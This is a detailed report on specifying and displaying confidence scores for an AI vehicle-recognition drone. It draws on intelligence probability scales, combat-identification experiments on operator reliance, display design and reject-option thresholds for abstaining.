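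The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems cautions against comparisons such as "detects targets as well as humans". Such a requirement doesn't specify whether the system must match the best analyst or an average one, or whether it must match people's best or typical performance. The guidebook on autonomous systems, published seven months later, is more favorable to human baselines, although it acknowledges that suitable ones may not exist. A program can reconcile the two guidebooks by testing its own analysts on the same footage as the system and writing the resulting figure into the specification.

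A requirement can also be testable in principle but too expensive to test. The drone, for example, would have to fly for 2,500 hours to collect a million detections. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems therefore recommends that testers help judge whether a program can afford to test a requirement before the program adopts it.

Programs still have to choose their own measures and limits. According to the guidebook on autonomous systems, the choice of metrics depends on context, and defining a safety boundary that software can check during operation is a significant challenge. Staff of the Pentagon's AI office and outside researchers proposed *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which requires developers to assess risk but lets them choose the method.

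Under their framework, a program justifies the claim that a system will work without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". Many fail-safe requirements apply when a system leaves its intended conditions. The drone's defined scope should therefore include recognizing that it has left those conditions and responding correctly. Otherwise, the central safety claim will not cover its fallback behavior.

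### Setting numbers early

One objection is that early numbers are arbitrary. When a program writes its first specification, perhaps nobody knows yet how well a recognizer can tell launchers from trucks in haze. A 5% error limit might rule out a useful drone, or it might be so easy to meet that the developer stops improving the software too soon. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems partly accepts this objection, and expects that fuller test data will let programs accept a shortfall on one minimum in exchange for better results elsewhere, as long as the mission still succeeds.

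But a program can settle the form of a requirement before it sets the number. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of an aircraft that must begin braking within "TBD" (to be determined) seconds of landing. The EARS paper likewise leaves a blank for the minimum fuel flow in flight. For the drone, the first contract could require the developer to measure error and coverage on an agreed test set. The program could then set provisional limits after the prototype tests and final ones before fielding. The developer would know from the start that a system that abstains on everything will fail.

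The guidebook on autonomous systems supports this kind of staging. It describes certifying a system for a few tasks first and adding more as it improves, so the drone might begin with open roads in daylight. It also suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough, but notes that most models for doing this ignore changes in the environment. Steady improvement over desert roads would therefore be little help in predicting how the drone will perform in its first winter in a forest.

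Staging works less well for time limits, because a two-second limit on detecting a frozen picture may determine which camera and computer the drone carries. Changing the limit after the developer has chosen the hardware could be expensive. The program should settle such limits early, even if it leaves the error rate open.

The program could also leave a blank unfilled, or fill it with whatever the finished drone achieves. Each blank therefore needs a deadline, an official responsible for filling it, and a mission-based reason for the value chosen. Some limits should also be fixed, so that the program cannot loosen them in exchange for better performance elsewhere. If the drone raised its coverage to 90% and its error rate to 7%, headquarters would receive 40 more labels an hour, but wrong labels would rise from 16 to about 25. A commander might accept that if the drone was confusing one type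 of military truck with another, but not if it was labeling civilian vehicles as launchers.

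## Choosing a scale for confidence: what intelligence standards offer

A specification can require the drone to attach a score to every label without defining how the analyst at headquarters sees that score. The score might appear as a percentage, a band such as 80–95%, a word such as "likely", or a color. Intelligence agencies have argued about this choice since the early 1950s, and their rules are the best-developed military precedent.

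### Kent's chart

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had about 65% in mind, and the official had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked the other board members, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the phrase with different odds in mind. Kent recounts this in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

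Kent and a colleague tried to attach numbers to the words. Their first chart had 11 grades, but they dropped it because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second had five: almost certain (93%, give or take about 6 points), probable (75%, give or take 12), chances about even (50%, give or take 10), probably not (30%, give or take 10) and almost certainly not (7%, give or take 5). Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on making the chart official.

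Kent kept the word "possible" off the chart and reserved it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. A recognizer needs a similar term, such as "not assessed", for when the drone meets a vehicle it has no basis for judging. Reporting "50%" would be wrong, because that means the odds are even. Military attachés in Kent's day already graded the content of reports from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (probably false), and used 6 for a report they could not judge.

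The essay also describes a task similar to the drone's. Photo-interpreters, who identified objects in aerial pictures, called an identification "possible" if it was more likely than the alternatives they had considered, and "probable" if the evidence was strong and the alternatives looked quite doubtful. Kent's terms for these were "probable" and "almost certain", respectively. Copying "probable" from a photo report into a national estimate would therefore have understated the evidence. The drone's labels could be misread in the same way when headquarters staff copy them into reports.

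### The American and British scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, now requires analysts to use one of two sets of seven terms when they express likelihood. A report that mixes the two sets must state that the paired terms mean the same thing. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

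| US range | US terms | UK range | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, or remote | Above 0 to about 5% | Remote chance |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | About 10–20% | Highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, or improbable | About 25–35% | Unlikely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | About 40% to under 50% | Realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | Likely, or probable | About 55–75% | Likely or probable |
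| 80–95% | Very likely, or highly probable | About 80–90% | Highly likely |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | About 95% to under 100% | Almost certain |

The gaps in the British scale are deliberate. Defence Intelligence (2023), part of the UK Ministry of Defence, explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. A human analyst whose estimate falls in a gap can round it to the nearest term. Software needs a written rule for scores that fall in a gap, such as 0.77, because the gaps cover 30 of the 100 percentage points. The American scale has a smaller version of this problem. Its neighboring bands share an edge, so 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". It also has no term for a score of 99.8%.

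Both scales also suit statements that are either true or false, whereas a recognizer chooses among several classes. With three classes, the winning label can have a score of only 0.40. On the American scale, the drone would report "launcher, unlikely", which looks like a contradiction. A program that reports confidence in words needs a rule for labels below 50%, perhaps listing the two leading classes or withholding the label.

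Allies also define the words differently. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces NATO's five-term scale: highly unlikely (under 10%), unlikely (10–40%), even chance (40–60%), likely (60–90%) and highly likely (over 90%). A label with a score of 0.84 is "likely" on NATO's scale, "very likely" on the US scale, "highly likely" on the British scale and "probable" on Kent's chart. An American officer who read NATO's "likely" by the US scale would put the chance at 80% at most.

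### How readers interpret the words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written advice to President John F. Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which he took as favorable odds. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts the episode, and experiments suggest that such misreadings are common.

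Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019) showed eight sentences from US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. When they saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. When the official range followed the word in parentheses, the overlap rose to 66%. A link to the full table raised it only to 39%, and a pop-up note to 40%, largely because about half of the participants never opened them. Definitions of the drone's confidence terms would therefore probably help little if operators had to open a help menu to see them.

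Adding a word to a number may not help either. Mandel and Irwin showed NATO's scale to 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States, then gave them a forecast about displaced civilians that used a word, a numerical range or both. Among those who had seen the full scale, 40% of those given only a word made a best guess inside the official range, compared with 69% of those given only the numbers and 69% of those given both. In the word-only group, 37% answered almost exactly 50%, whether the word was "likely" or "unlikely". Some of them may have meant that they did not know.

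The British scale includes the phrase "realistic possibility". When more than 5,000 people took an online quiz that asked for the probability behind each of 19 phrases, their answers varied most for this one, according to Kucharski in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. The quiz gave no context and people chose to take it, so British officials' answers could well vary less.

None of these participants was a trained operator who sees the same few words hundreds of times a day. Training might help, but not reliably. Wintle and colleagues cite earlier research in which weather forecasters learned fixed meanings for such phrases, yet their interpretations still varied as much as other people's when the context changed.

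Single numbers are also easier to combine across reports. If five separate objects are each labeled "launcher, 84%", and the scores are well calibrated, an analyst can expect about four real launchers. The analyst can't do that sum with "very likely". In experiments that included intelligence analysts, *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* found that people calculated more accurately with single probabilities than with words. Ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 were no better than words, which is a reason to show the score as well as its band.

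Verbal probabilities can also convey advice that nobody intended. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that they conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than probability, while numbers conveyed probability more clearly than recommendations. This matters when the reader is choosing targets. Colors are probably worse, since green already means "go" to most people. They also need numerical definitions as much as words do. The US Department of Homeland Security used a color scale for the risk of terrorism from 2003 to 2011, which Friedman and colleagues classify as vague.

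### The accuracy lost in bands

Critics argue that nobody can judge world events finely enough to justify using percentages. Friedman and colleagues tested this claim with 888,328 forecasts about events such as elections and nuclear tests, which 1,832 volunteers made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its band and measured how much accuracy fell.

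Their measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 84% scores 0.026 if the event occurs and 0.706 if it does not.

Rounding forecasts into the seven bands of Directive 203 made the average score 0.7% worse. Three equal bands, which correspond to low, medium and high, made it 11.8% worse, and two bands made it 31.4% worse. For the top 2% of forecasters, the average score was 6.1% worse with the directive's bands and 236% worse with three. These percentages are large partly because the best forecasters' scores were already small, and partly because a few questions raised the averages. The median loss for the top group was 1.7% with the directive's bands and 55% with three.

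The best forecasters lose the most accuracy on a coarse scale because they can justify scores near 0% or 100%. Suppose the drone gives a group of labels a score of 0.99, and 99% of them are right. The expected Brier score is then 0.0099. If the screen shows only "high", and the reader takes that as the midpoint of the top third of the scale (83%), the Brier score rises to 0.034, about three and a half times as high. The directive's top band, with a midpoint of 97%, raises it only to 0.0103.

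The arithmetic behind these losses also applies to a recognizer, although the losses themselves don't transfer directly from election forecasting. It makes a high-medium-low display a poor choice for a good recognizer. Bands also cause trouble when they straddle a decision threshold. If headquarters sends a second drone to confirm any launcher label below 70%, its staff cannot apply the rule to a label marked "likely", which covers 55–80%. A program that uses bands should put their edges at the thresholds where decisions change.

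*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an article by a former US analyst in The Cipher Brief, proposes reducing the scale to four bands. In the analyst's experience of thousands of assessments, only a tiny share used the official scale, and no one can forecast human behavior to within five points. The first problem does not arise with software, which applies any scale without effort. The second should be answered with test data. One reason the British government gives for using words is that most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so a percentage would look too precise. A recognizer's score, by contrast, comes from a calculation that testers can check against thousands of known vehicles.

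A percentage can still look too precise. If the specification allows scores to be off by 0.05, "84.37%" has two digits too many. Whole percentages are a reasonable compromise. Rounding to the nearest five points would be too coarse at the top of the scale, where 95% means one wrong label in 20 and 99% means one in 100. It would also turn 98% into 100%, which a screen should never show for a label that might be wrong.

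### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

Directive 203 distinguishes an analyst's judgment of how likely an event is from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. A report must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin. Most people would say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst might also judge something 90% likely on the word of one source but have low confidence in that judgment.

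Intelligence agencies learned to explain the basis for their confidence after a major failure, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. That estimate was among those that used confidence language without explanation, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 with a law on the quality of analysis, and under the 2007 version of Directive 203, analysts had to state their level of confidence and explain it.

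Intelligence professionals still blur confidence and probability. In a 2017 assessment, the CIA and the FBI expressed "high confidence", and the National Security Agency "moderate confidence", that Russian President Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. Friedman and colleagues point out that the assessment's key judgments used none of the official terms for probability.

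The drone's software attaches a number to each label. Engineers call this number a confidence score, but in the directive's terms it is a likelihood. An intelligence officer who sees "confidence: high" beside a launcher label may conclude that the evidence is solid, when the software has only given that label a high softmax score. The screen should say "chance that this label is correct" instead.

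The directive's distinction between likelihood and confidence only partly matches the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In some cases the two line up. A blurred vehicle that testers know to be a launcher half the time resembles the coin, and an unfamiliar launcher labeled "civilian vehicle, 97%" resembles the 90% judgment from one source. But an analyst's estimate of likelihood already reflects what the analyst does not know, so it is not purely aleatoric. Analytic confidence also covers more than missing knowledge. The UK government rates it as high, moderate or low on three criteria: the information available, the rigor of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the situation.

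A developer therefore needs to base the confidence rating on evidence other than the score, such as whether testers covered this weather and viewing angle, whether the camera is working properly, and how old the picture is. If the system automatically relabels 0.84 as "moderate confidence", the rating only repeats the score.

### How far the comparison with analysts holds

Some evidence suggests that intelligence estimates deserve trust. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made over about six years. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a number on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10, and outside experts later recorded whether the event had happened. In 94% of cases, the outcome was the one the analysts had rated more likely.

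Their main fault was excessive caution. Events the analysts rated as probable happened more often than the numbers implied, and events they rated as improbable happened less often. On average, the numbers were 12.7 points away from perfect calibration. The researchers cut this to 4.6 points by moving each forecast to a more extreme value on the same scale, for example from 75% to 90%. A follow-up paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), again found very good calibration and too little confidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that the analysts had expressed in words.

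These results slightly overstate the analysts' performance. The 2014 study left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, although accuracy stayed high when the researchers included them with partial scores. The researchers also tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, and they advised other agencies not to copy it without studying their own record. The correction could be harmful if applied to a recognizer. The Air Force program that General Simpson described was overconfident, so pushing its scores toward the extremes would have made them worse.

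The drone makes 1,514 detections in under four hours, so its developers can check and correct its scores far faster than any agency can check its analysts. This works only if someone knows what the vehicles really were, which is easy to establish on a test range, but headquarters may never find out what a vehicle near a front line was.

A large number of labels can also be falsely reassuring, because the errors are not independent. If an opponent starts using a new truck that resembles a launcher, the drone may mislabel every one of them, each time with a score of 0.84. An analyst could make the same mistake, but managers reviewed the Canadian analysts' forecasts before publication, and a manager can ask an analyst to explain the basis for a judgment. Nobody can check 400 labels an hour that way, so the drone has to provide some of the explanation with each label.

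### One detection in each format

The table shows the drone's output, "launcher, 0.84", in each format. The last row shows amber on the assumption that the program has assigned that color to scores from 0.70 to 0.90.

| Format | What the analyst sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Launcher, 84% | May look more exact than the tests justify |
| Band | Launcher, 80–95% | Looks the same for 81% and 94% |
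| Word | Launcher, very likely (US), highly likely (UK) or likely (NATO) | Readers supply their own numbers, and allies use different words |
| Word and percentage | Launcher, very likely (84%) | Takes more space, with little sign that the word helps |
| Color | Launcher, amber | Means nothing without a key, and may suggest an action |

Every version needs a second line giving the source and age of the image, such as "Infrared camera, drone 2, image taken at 14:02, 6 minutes ago". The 84% score describes the vehicle in the image and doesn't fall as the image ages. ODNI lists the age of information among the factors that affect source quality, and age matters even more for vehicles. A launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour travels 4 kilometers in six minutes.

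On the evidence from readers, the percentage is the best default. A fuller message would add the other classes, since the directive also expects analysts to assess plausible alternatives, and a separate statement about the evidence:

- **Label:** Air-defense launcher. Chance that this label is correct: 84%.
- **Alternatives:** Other military vehicle 11%, civilian vehicle 4%.
- **Basis:** Weak. One image, in haze, at an angle that testers rarely covered.
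- **Source and age:** Infrared camera, drone 2, image taken at 14:02, 6 minutes ago.

A commander may care more about the 4% than the 84%. An analyst handling a new label every nine seconds will not read all four lines, so the ground station could first show only the percentage and the age, with the rest on request. When the basis is weak, it should also be shown from the start, because few people will look up the details of a label they have no reason to doubt.

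The corresponding requirement might read: "The ground station shall show beside each label the chance that the label is correct, as a whole percentage from 1% to 99%, and the time since the sensor recorded the image." A tester can check that by looking at the screen. Whatever the analyst sees, the drone should also store the unrounded score and the time of each image, because testers could not distinguish a fault at 81% from one at 94% if the log contained only "very likely".

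## Showing confidence to operators: what experiments found

A percentage beside each label is useful only if it helps the analyst make better decisions. Suppose the drone's 80 lowest-scoring labels contain 16 of its 32 errors, and an analyst rechecks those 80. If the analyst corrects 12 wrong labels and changes 4 right ones to wrong ones, the number of correct labels rises from 368 (92%) to 376 (94%). If the analyst corrects 12 but changes 16 right ones to wrong ones, it falls to 364 (91%).

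The closest military experiments concern combat identification, the task of telling friends, enemies and neutral people apart. Participants usually judged one person at a time and decided whether to shoot, so the results apply only loosely to an analyst who checks labels on vehicles.

### How "unknown" comes to mean "enemy"

One common kind of identification aid queries a target and waits for a reply. Bryant (2009) describes an infantry version in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian defense research. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The aid can confirm a friend but never an enemy, because a target that does not reply may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

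A soldier who takes a target's failure to reply as a sign of an enemy is partly right. If a patrol meets 60 friendly soldiers, 20 enemies and 20 civilians, and the friendly soldiers' transponders answer 90% of the time, then 6 friends, all 20 enemies and all 20 civilians will fail to reply. Enemies make up 43% of these silent targets, compared with 20% of everyone the patrol meets. If the transponders answer only half the time, the figure falls to 29%. The soldier sees the same "unknown" in both cases, and most of the silent targets are still friends or civilians.

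Expecting an attack can make the error more likely. In another experiment that Bryant summarizes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a village in a modified video game and judged whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some rounds, the instructions warned of a general threat. The warning led participants to report more enemies but did not make them significantly better at spotting real ones. They also mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often. The experiment did not test "unknown" replies, but such a warning would probably make soldiers more likely to read one as hostile.

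Abstention creates the same problem for the drone. Suppose it withholds labels from 80 vehicles, 12 of which are launchers. Launchers then make up 15% of the unlabeled vehicles, compared with 10% of all vehicles on the road. An analyst who treated "not assessed" as "probably a launcher" would be wrong about 68 of the 80.

### Over-reliance and disuse

Over-reliance means trusting automation more than its performance justifies, and disuse means neglecting or rejecting automation that would help. An analyst may accept the drone's wrong labels through over-reliance or throw out correct ones through disuse. Identifying either requires a pattern over many labels, because a single mistake can follow from a reasonable decision, such as accepting a label with a well-calibrated score of 0.99 that turns out to be wrong. An analyst who accepts labels scored 0.55 as readily as labels scored 0.95, for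 example, is relying too much on the low-scored ones.

Greg Jamieson's group at the University of Toronto and Canadian defense scientists found earlier measures of reliance unclear, so they developed one from signal detection theory. It uses two rates: the share of enemies a soldier correctly engages (the hit rate, $H$) and the share of friends a soldier wrongly engages (the false alarm rate, $F$). Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two groups apart, is

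$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. A soldier who shoots 90% of enemies and 20% of friends has a sensitivity of about 2.1. So does a soldier who shoots 80% of enemies and 10% of friends. They are equally good at telling friend from enemy, but one is readier to shoot. That readiness is called response bias.

The researchers could then calculate the best response bias for a given aid and compare it with what each participant did. In a simplified form, the soldier should shoot only if what he or she sees is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from an enemy as from anyone else:

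$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{\text{wrong shot}}}{C_{\text{missed enemy}}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the target is an enemy given the aid's response, and the $C$ terms are the harms from the two mistakes. If a wrong shot is five times as harmful as a missed enemy, $\beta$ is 6.5 for the patrol whose transponders answer 90% of the time and 12.5 for the one whose transponders answer half the time. A soldier who shoots on weaker visual evidence than $\beta$ requires relies too much on the "unknown" response, and one who demands much stronger evidence relies on it too little.

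### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this measure to test whether people rely on an identification aid more appropriately when they know its true reliability. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. They tended to trust an aid they believed was reliable, and to rely on an aid they trusted, but their trust did not match its real accuracy. Telling them the aid's true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance.

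The Toronto group also varied how the simulated aid switched on and what form its feedback took, because real prototypes differ from laboratory versions. These changes generally did not affect how much participants relied on the aid, but did affect how much they trusted it. A contractor's results with a mock-up may therefore not hold for the finished ground station.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of displaying reliability. One display used a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a continuous proportion. They also compared putting this information inside the identification symbol with putting it beside the symbol. The degrading graphic helped participants tell friend from enemy, and putting the information inside the symbol led to more appropriate reliance. Bryant reports the direction of these effects but not their size,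 so a requirement writer cannot use them to predict how many errors a better display would prevent.

Jamieson and Hollands later studied a different aid, which draws yellow boxes around possible targets in a rifle sight. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the researchers could set the aid to detect friends more readily than enemies, so that a box was a hint that the target was a friend. Participants who knew about this bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased.

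Jamieson concluded that such an aid does not have to be perfect, and that developers could work on explaining its reliability instead of trying to eliminate its faults. This works only while the explanation remains true. If the enemy changed its uniforms and the bias reversed, the soldiers who best understood the original bias might be misled the most.

### Scores that change from case to case

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment with a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. Pilots matched their trust to the system's performance better when they saw its current confidence and how that confidence had recently changed than when they saw an overall reliability figure. McGuirl and Sarter point out that an overall figure, like a constant score, gives users little help with individual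 cases. A confidence trend could also help the drone's analyst, since scores that fall steadily over ten minutes may point to worsening haze or a dirty lens.

The calibration of the scores also matters. Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI adviser, and found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. Logic puzzles allow more time to think than a firefight does, so this is better evidence about headquarters analysts than about infantry soldiers.

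A US Army experiment had less encouraging results (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*). The researchers recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analyzed data from 29. In virtual reality, each soldier watched a figure in camouflage walk toward them from 50 or 75 meters away and had to call it friendly or enemy. The camouflage was friendly, enemy or a blend of the two. To add to their workload, the soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

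In one round, the soldiers saw only a box around the figure. In the others, they also saw an estimate of the chance that it was an enemy, shown as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached. The researchers expected both displays to reduce errors, the dots more than the bar, but found little evidence that either changed the overall error rate.

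The displays did seem to change the kind of error soldiers made. Soldiers are normally cautious about calling someone an enemy. The table shows the estimated error rate for distant figures in unblended camouflage.

| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With either estimate on screen, the soldiers were no longer cautious about figures that started farther away. For figures that started closer, they stayed cautious with all three displays. Wrong "enemy" answers, the mistakes that lead to friendly fire, appeared to double, but this increase is uncertain because the sample was small and the margins of error are wide.

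Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the target well. The soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average, and a person walking briskly covers only about 6 meters in that time. So for distant figures, the soldiers were probably relying on the estimate while it was still near its least accurate.

### Whether operators ignore probabilities in combat

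In the Army experiment, confidence estimates changed soldiers' answers about distant targets but did not make the soldiers more accurate overall. When the target was close, they seemed to trust their own eyes. The Canadian participants adjusted their reliance on the aid once they knew how reliable it was. These results only partly support some critics' claim that nobody reads percentages under fire. A more likely danger is that operators will use a score most when they cannot check it.

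Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. One exception is *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, in which 12 US military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that dimmed their view. Their identification aid was right either 100% or 60% of the time, and both its reliability and the goggles affected the results. Bryant's project planned a test during a field exercise but canceled it because organizers were reluctant to disrupt their training plans for an experiment. At one candidate exercise in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, were helping to run the event, so they contributed no data.

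Lack of time is a stronger objection to showing operators confidence than lack of interest. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. A Russian summary of the coverage, Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), adds the concern that operators may not have time to check a targeting system's output. It says the issue is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

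Neither report gives a minimum checking time, but a program can calculate its own. The drone sends a label every nine seconds, or 400 an hour. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one analyst can check only 120 of them. Checking just the 80 lowest-scoring labels takes 40 minutes of each hour and leaves 320 unchecked, 16 of them wrong. On these figures, the score is most useful for deciding which labels the analyst sees first. Checking is useful only if the analyst also has the authority to hold back a label that fails.

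### What the display should show

The evidence supports different displays for different situations.

| Situation | What the operator should see |
|---|---|
| The operator has time to check the label | A percentage beside the label |
| The operator must act within seconds | A warning mark on low-scoring labels only |
| The system declines to give a label | "Not assessed" and the reason, with no enemy symbol or color |
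| The score itself is unreliable | "Score not valid" in place of the number |
| The operator sends a query and gets no reply | Confirmation that the query went out |

A confidence percentage suits an analyst at headquarters, who can compare labels and order a second look. An operator with a few seconds may do better with alerts only for exceptions. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, by Okamura and Yamada, proposes a similar approach, a method that detects signs that a user trusts a system too much or too little and prompts the user only then.

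With an exception display, operators may take an unmarked label as guaranteed. If the drone marks its 80 lowest-scoring labels, one in five of the marked labels is wrong, but so is one in 20 of the unmarked ones. Training should include unmarked errors so that operators learn that unmarked labels can be wrong. Too many marks can also be harmful. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), a US Army study, found that false markings hurt performance more than missing ones. Its markings highlighted targets instead of warning about labels, so the result is only a reason for caution about marking too many labels.

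Lowering an unreliable score is the wrong way to show that it is unreliable, just as "50%" is the wrong way to report "not assessed". *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that identification software should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the user. The transferable belief model lets software assign belief to a group of classes as well as to a single class. The drone might assign 50% to "launcher", 20% to "some kind of military vehicle" and 30% to "any of the three classes". If it divided the last two amounts evenly among the classes each one covers, it would report "launcher, 70%" and hide the 30 points for which it has no evidence.

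Few operators could read three such figures quickly, so the display should remove the number when ignorance passes an agreed limit. The Canadian results support putting the notice where the score usually appears. They also support using a graphic that visibly degrades, but Gardony and colleagues caution that showing uncertainty within the box around a target could make the box harder to see. A sensible compromise is to keep the box's outline at full brightness and change only the score.

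A requirement for the drone might read: "If the monitor declares the scores invalid, then the ground station shall replace every affected score with 'Score not valid' and the reason within 1 second." The requirement also needs to cover labels that analysts have already passed on, since a target list may still show "launcher, 84%" from ten minutes earlier.

### Testing comprehension under load

Asking operators whether they like a display is a poor test of it. Monfort and colleagues found that users may not notice changes in their own performance, so testers have to measure decisions. The Department of Defense's manual for operational testing calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. But in its list of human-machine integration measures, "response time" means how quickly the system responds and "workload" means how much work the system can handle. A program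 that wants to know how long analysts take and how many labels they can check should add those measures to its own test plan.

A useful test would have trained analysts work through the same kind of footage at 400 detections an hour, with radio traffic and other normal duties. Testers could compare four versions of the display:

- labels with no scores
- labels with well-calibrated scores
- labels with scores that are far too high
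- labels whose scores become invalid partway through the hour

For each version, testers would record how often analysts accept wrong labels, how often they reject correct ones, and how long they take. The version with inflated scores recreates the fault that General Simpson described in the Air Force program. If analysts accept nearly every wrong label in that version, the program cannot rely on human review to protect against a badly calibrated recognizer.

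The test should also measure what analysts do with "not assessed". Testers could mix launchers, trucks and buses among the unlabeled vehicles and record how many the analysts pass on as suspected launchers without further evidence. A written quiz would not be enough, because an analyst may know what the phrase means and still treat an unlabeled vehicle as hostile when busy.

The number of participants limits what such a test can prove. Suppose the requirement is that at least 90% of trained analysts stop relying on the scores within 30 seconds after they become invalid. If all 20 analysts in a test do so, testers can claim with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of similar analysts would. They would need 29 successes out of 29 to support the 90% figure, and more participants if one failed.

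## Setting the rule for declining to classify

Someone has to choose the confidence score below which the drone withholds a label. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong label does, how much time and effort a review takes, and how often the reviewer gets the answer right.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 while studying character recognition. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. If the top label has a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$, while abstaining always costs $c$. The recognizer should answer when $1-p$ is no greater than $c$, which means

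$$p \ge 1-c$$

If headquarters would accept ten deferrals to avoid one wrong label, $c$ is 0.10, and the drone should send a label only when its score is at least 0.90. Scores need to be accurate mainly near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which $c$ is 0.2. Any label with a probability above 0.80 is then sent, whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

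The rule is optimal when four conditions hold, none of which the drone meets: the probabilities are exact, the list of classes is complete, all errors are equally harmful, and all abstentions are equally harmful.

Inaccurate probability estimates put the threshold in the wrong place. The Air Force program that General Simpson described was so overconfident that a threshold of 0.90 could have accepted most of its errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If the drone's scores were too high only for launchers, the program could require a score of 0.95 for a launcher label and 0.90 for any other label.

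Errors also differ in the harm they do. Consider only whether a vehicle is a launcher, and let $p$ be the probability that it is. If a false launcher label costs $C_F$ and a missed launcher costs $C_M$, the same comparison of costs gives two thresholds:

$$\text{"launcher" if } p \ge 1-\frac{c}{C_F}, \qquad \text{"not a launcher" if } p \le \frac{c}{C_M}$$

Suppose a false launcher label carries a loss of 20, a missed launcher 5 and a deferral 0.5. To minimize expected loss, the drone reports a launcher when the probability of one is at least 97.5%, rules it out when the probability is 10% or less, and defers to an analyst in between.

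*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a version of the rule for any number of classes. The software calculates the expected loss for each possible label and chooses the label with the lowest. It abstains if even that loss is greater than the loss assigned to abstaining.

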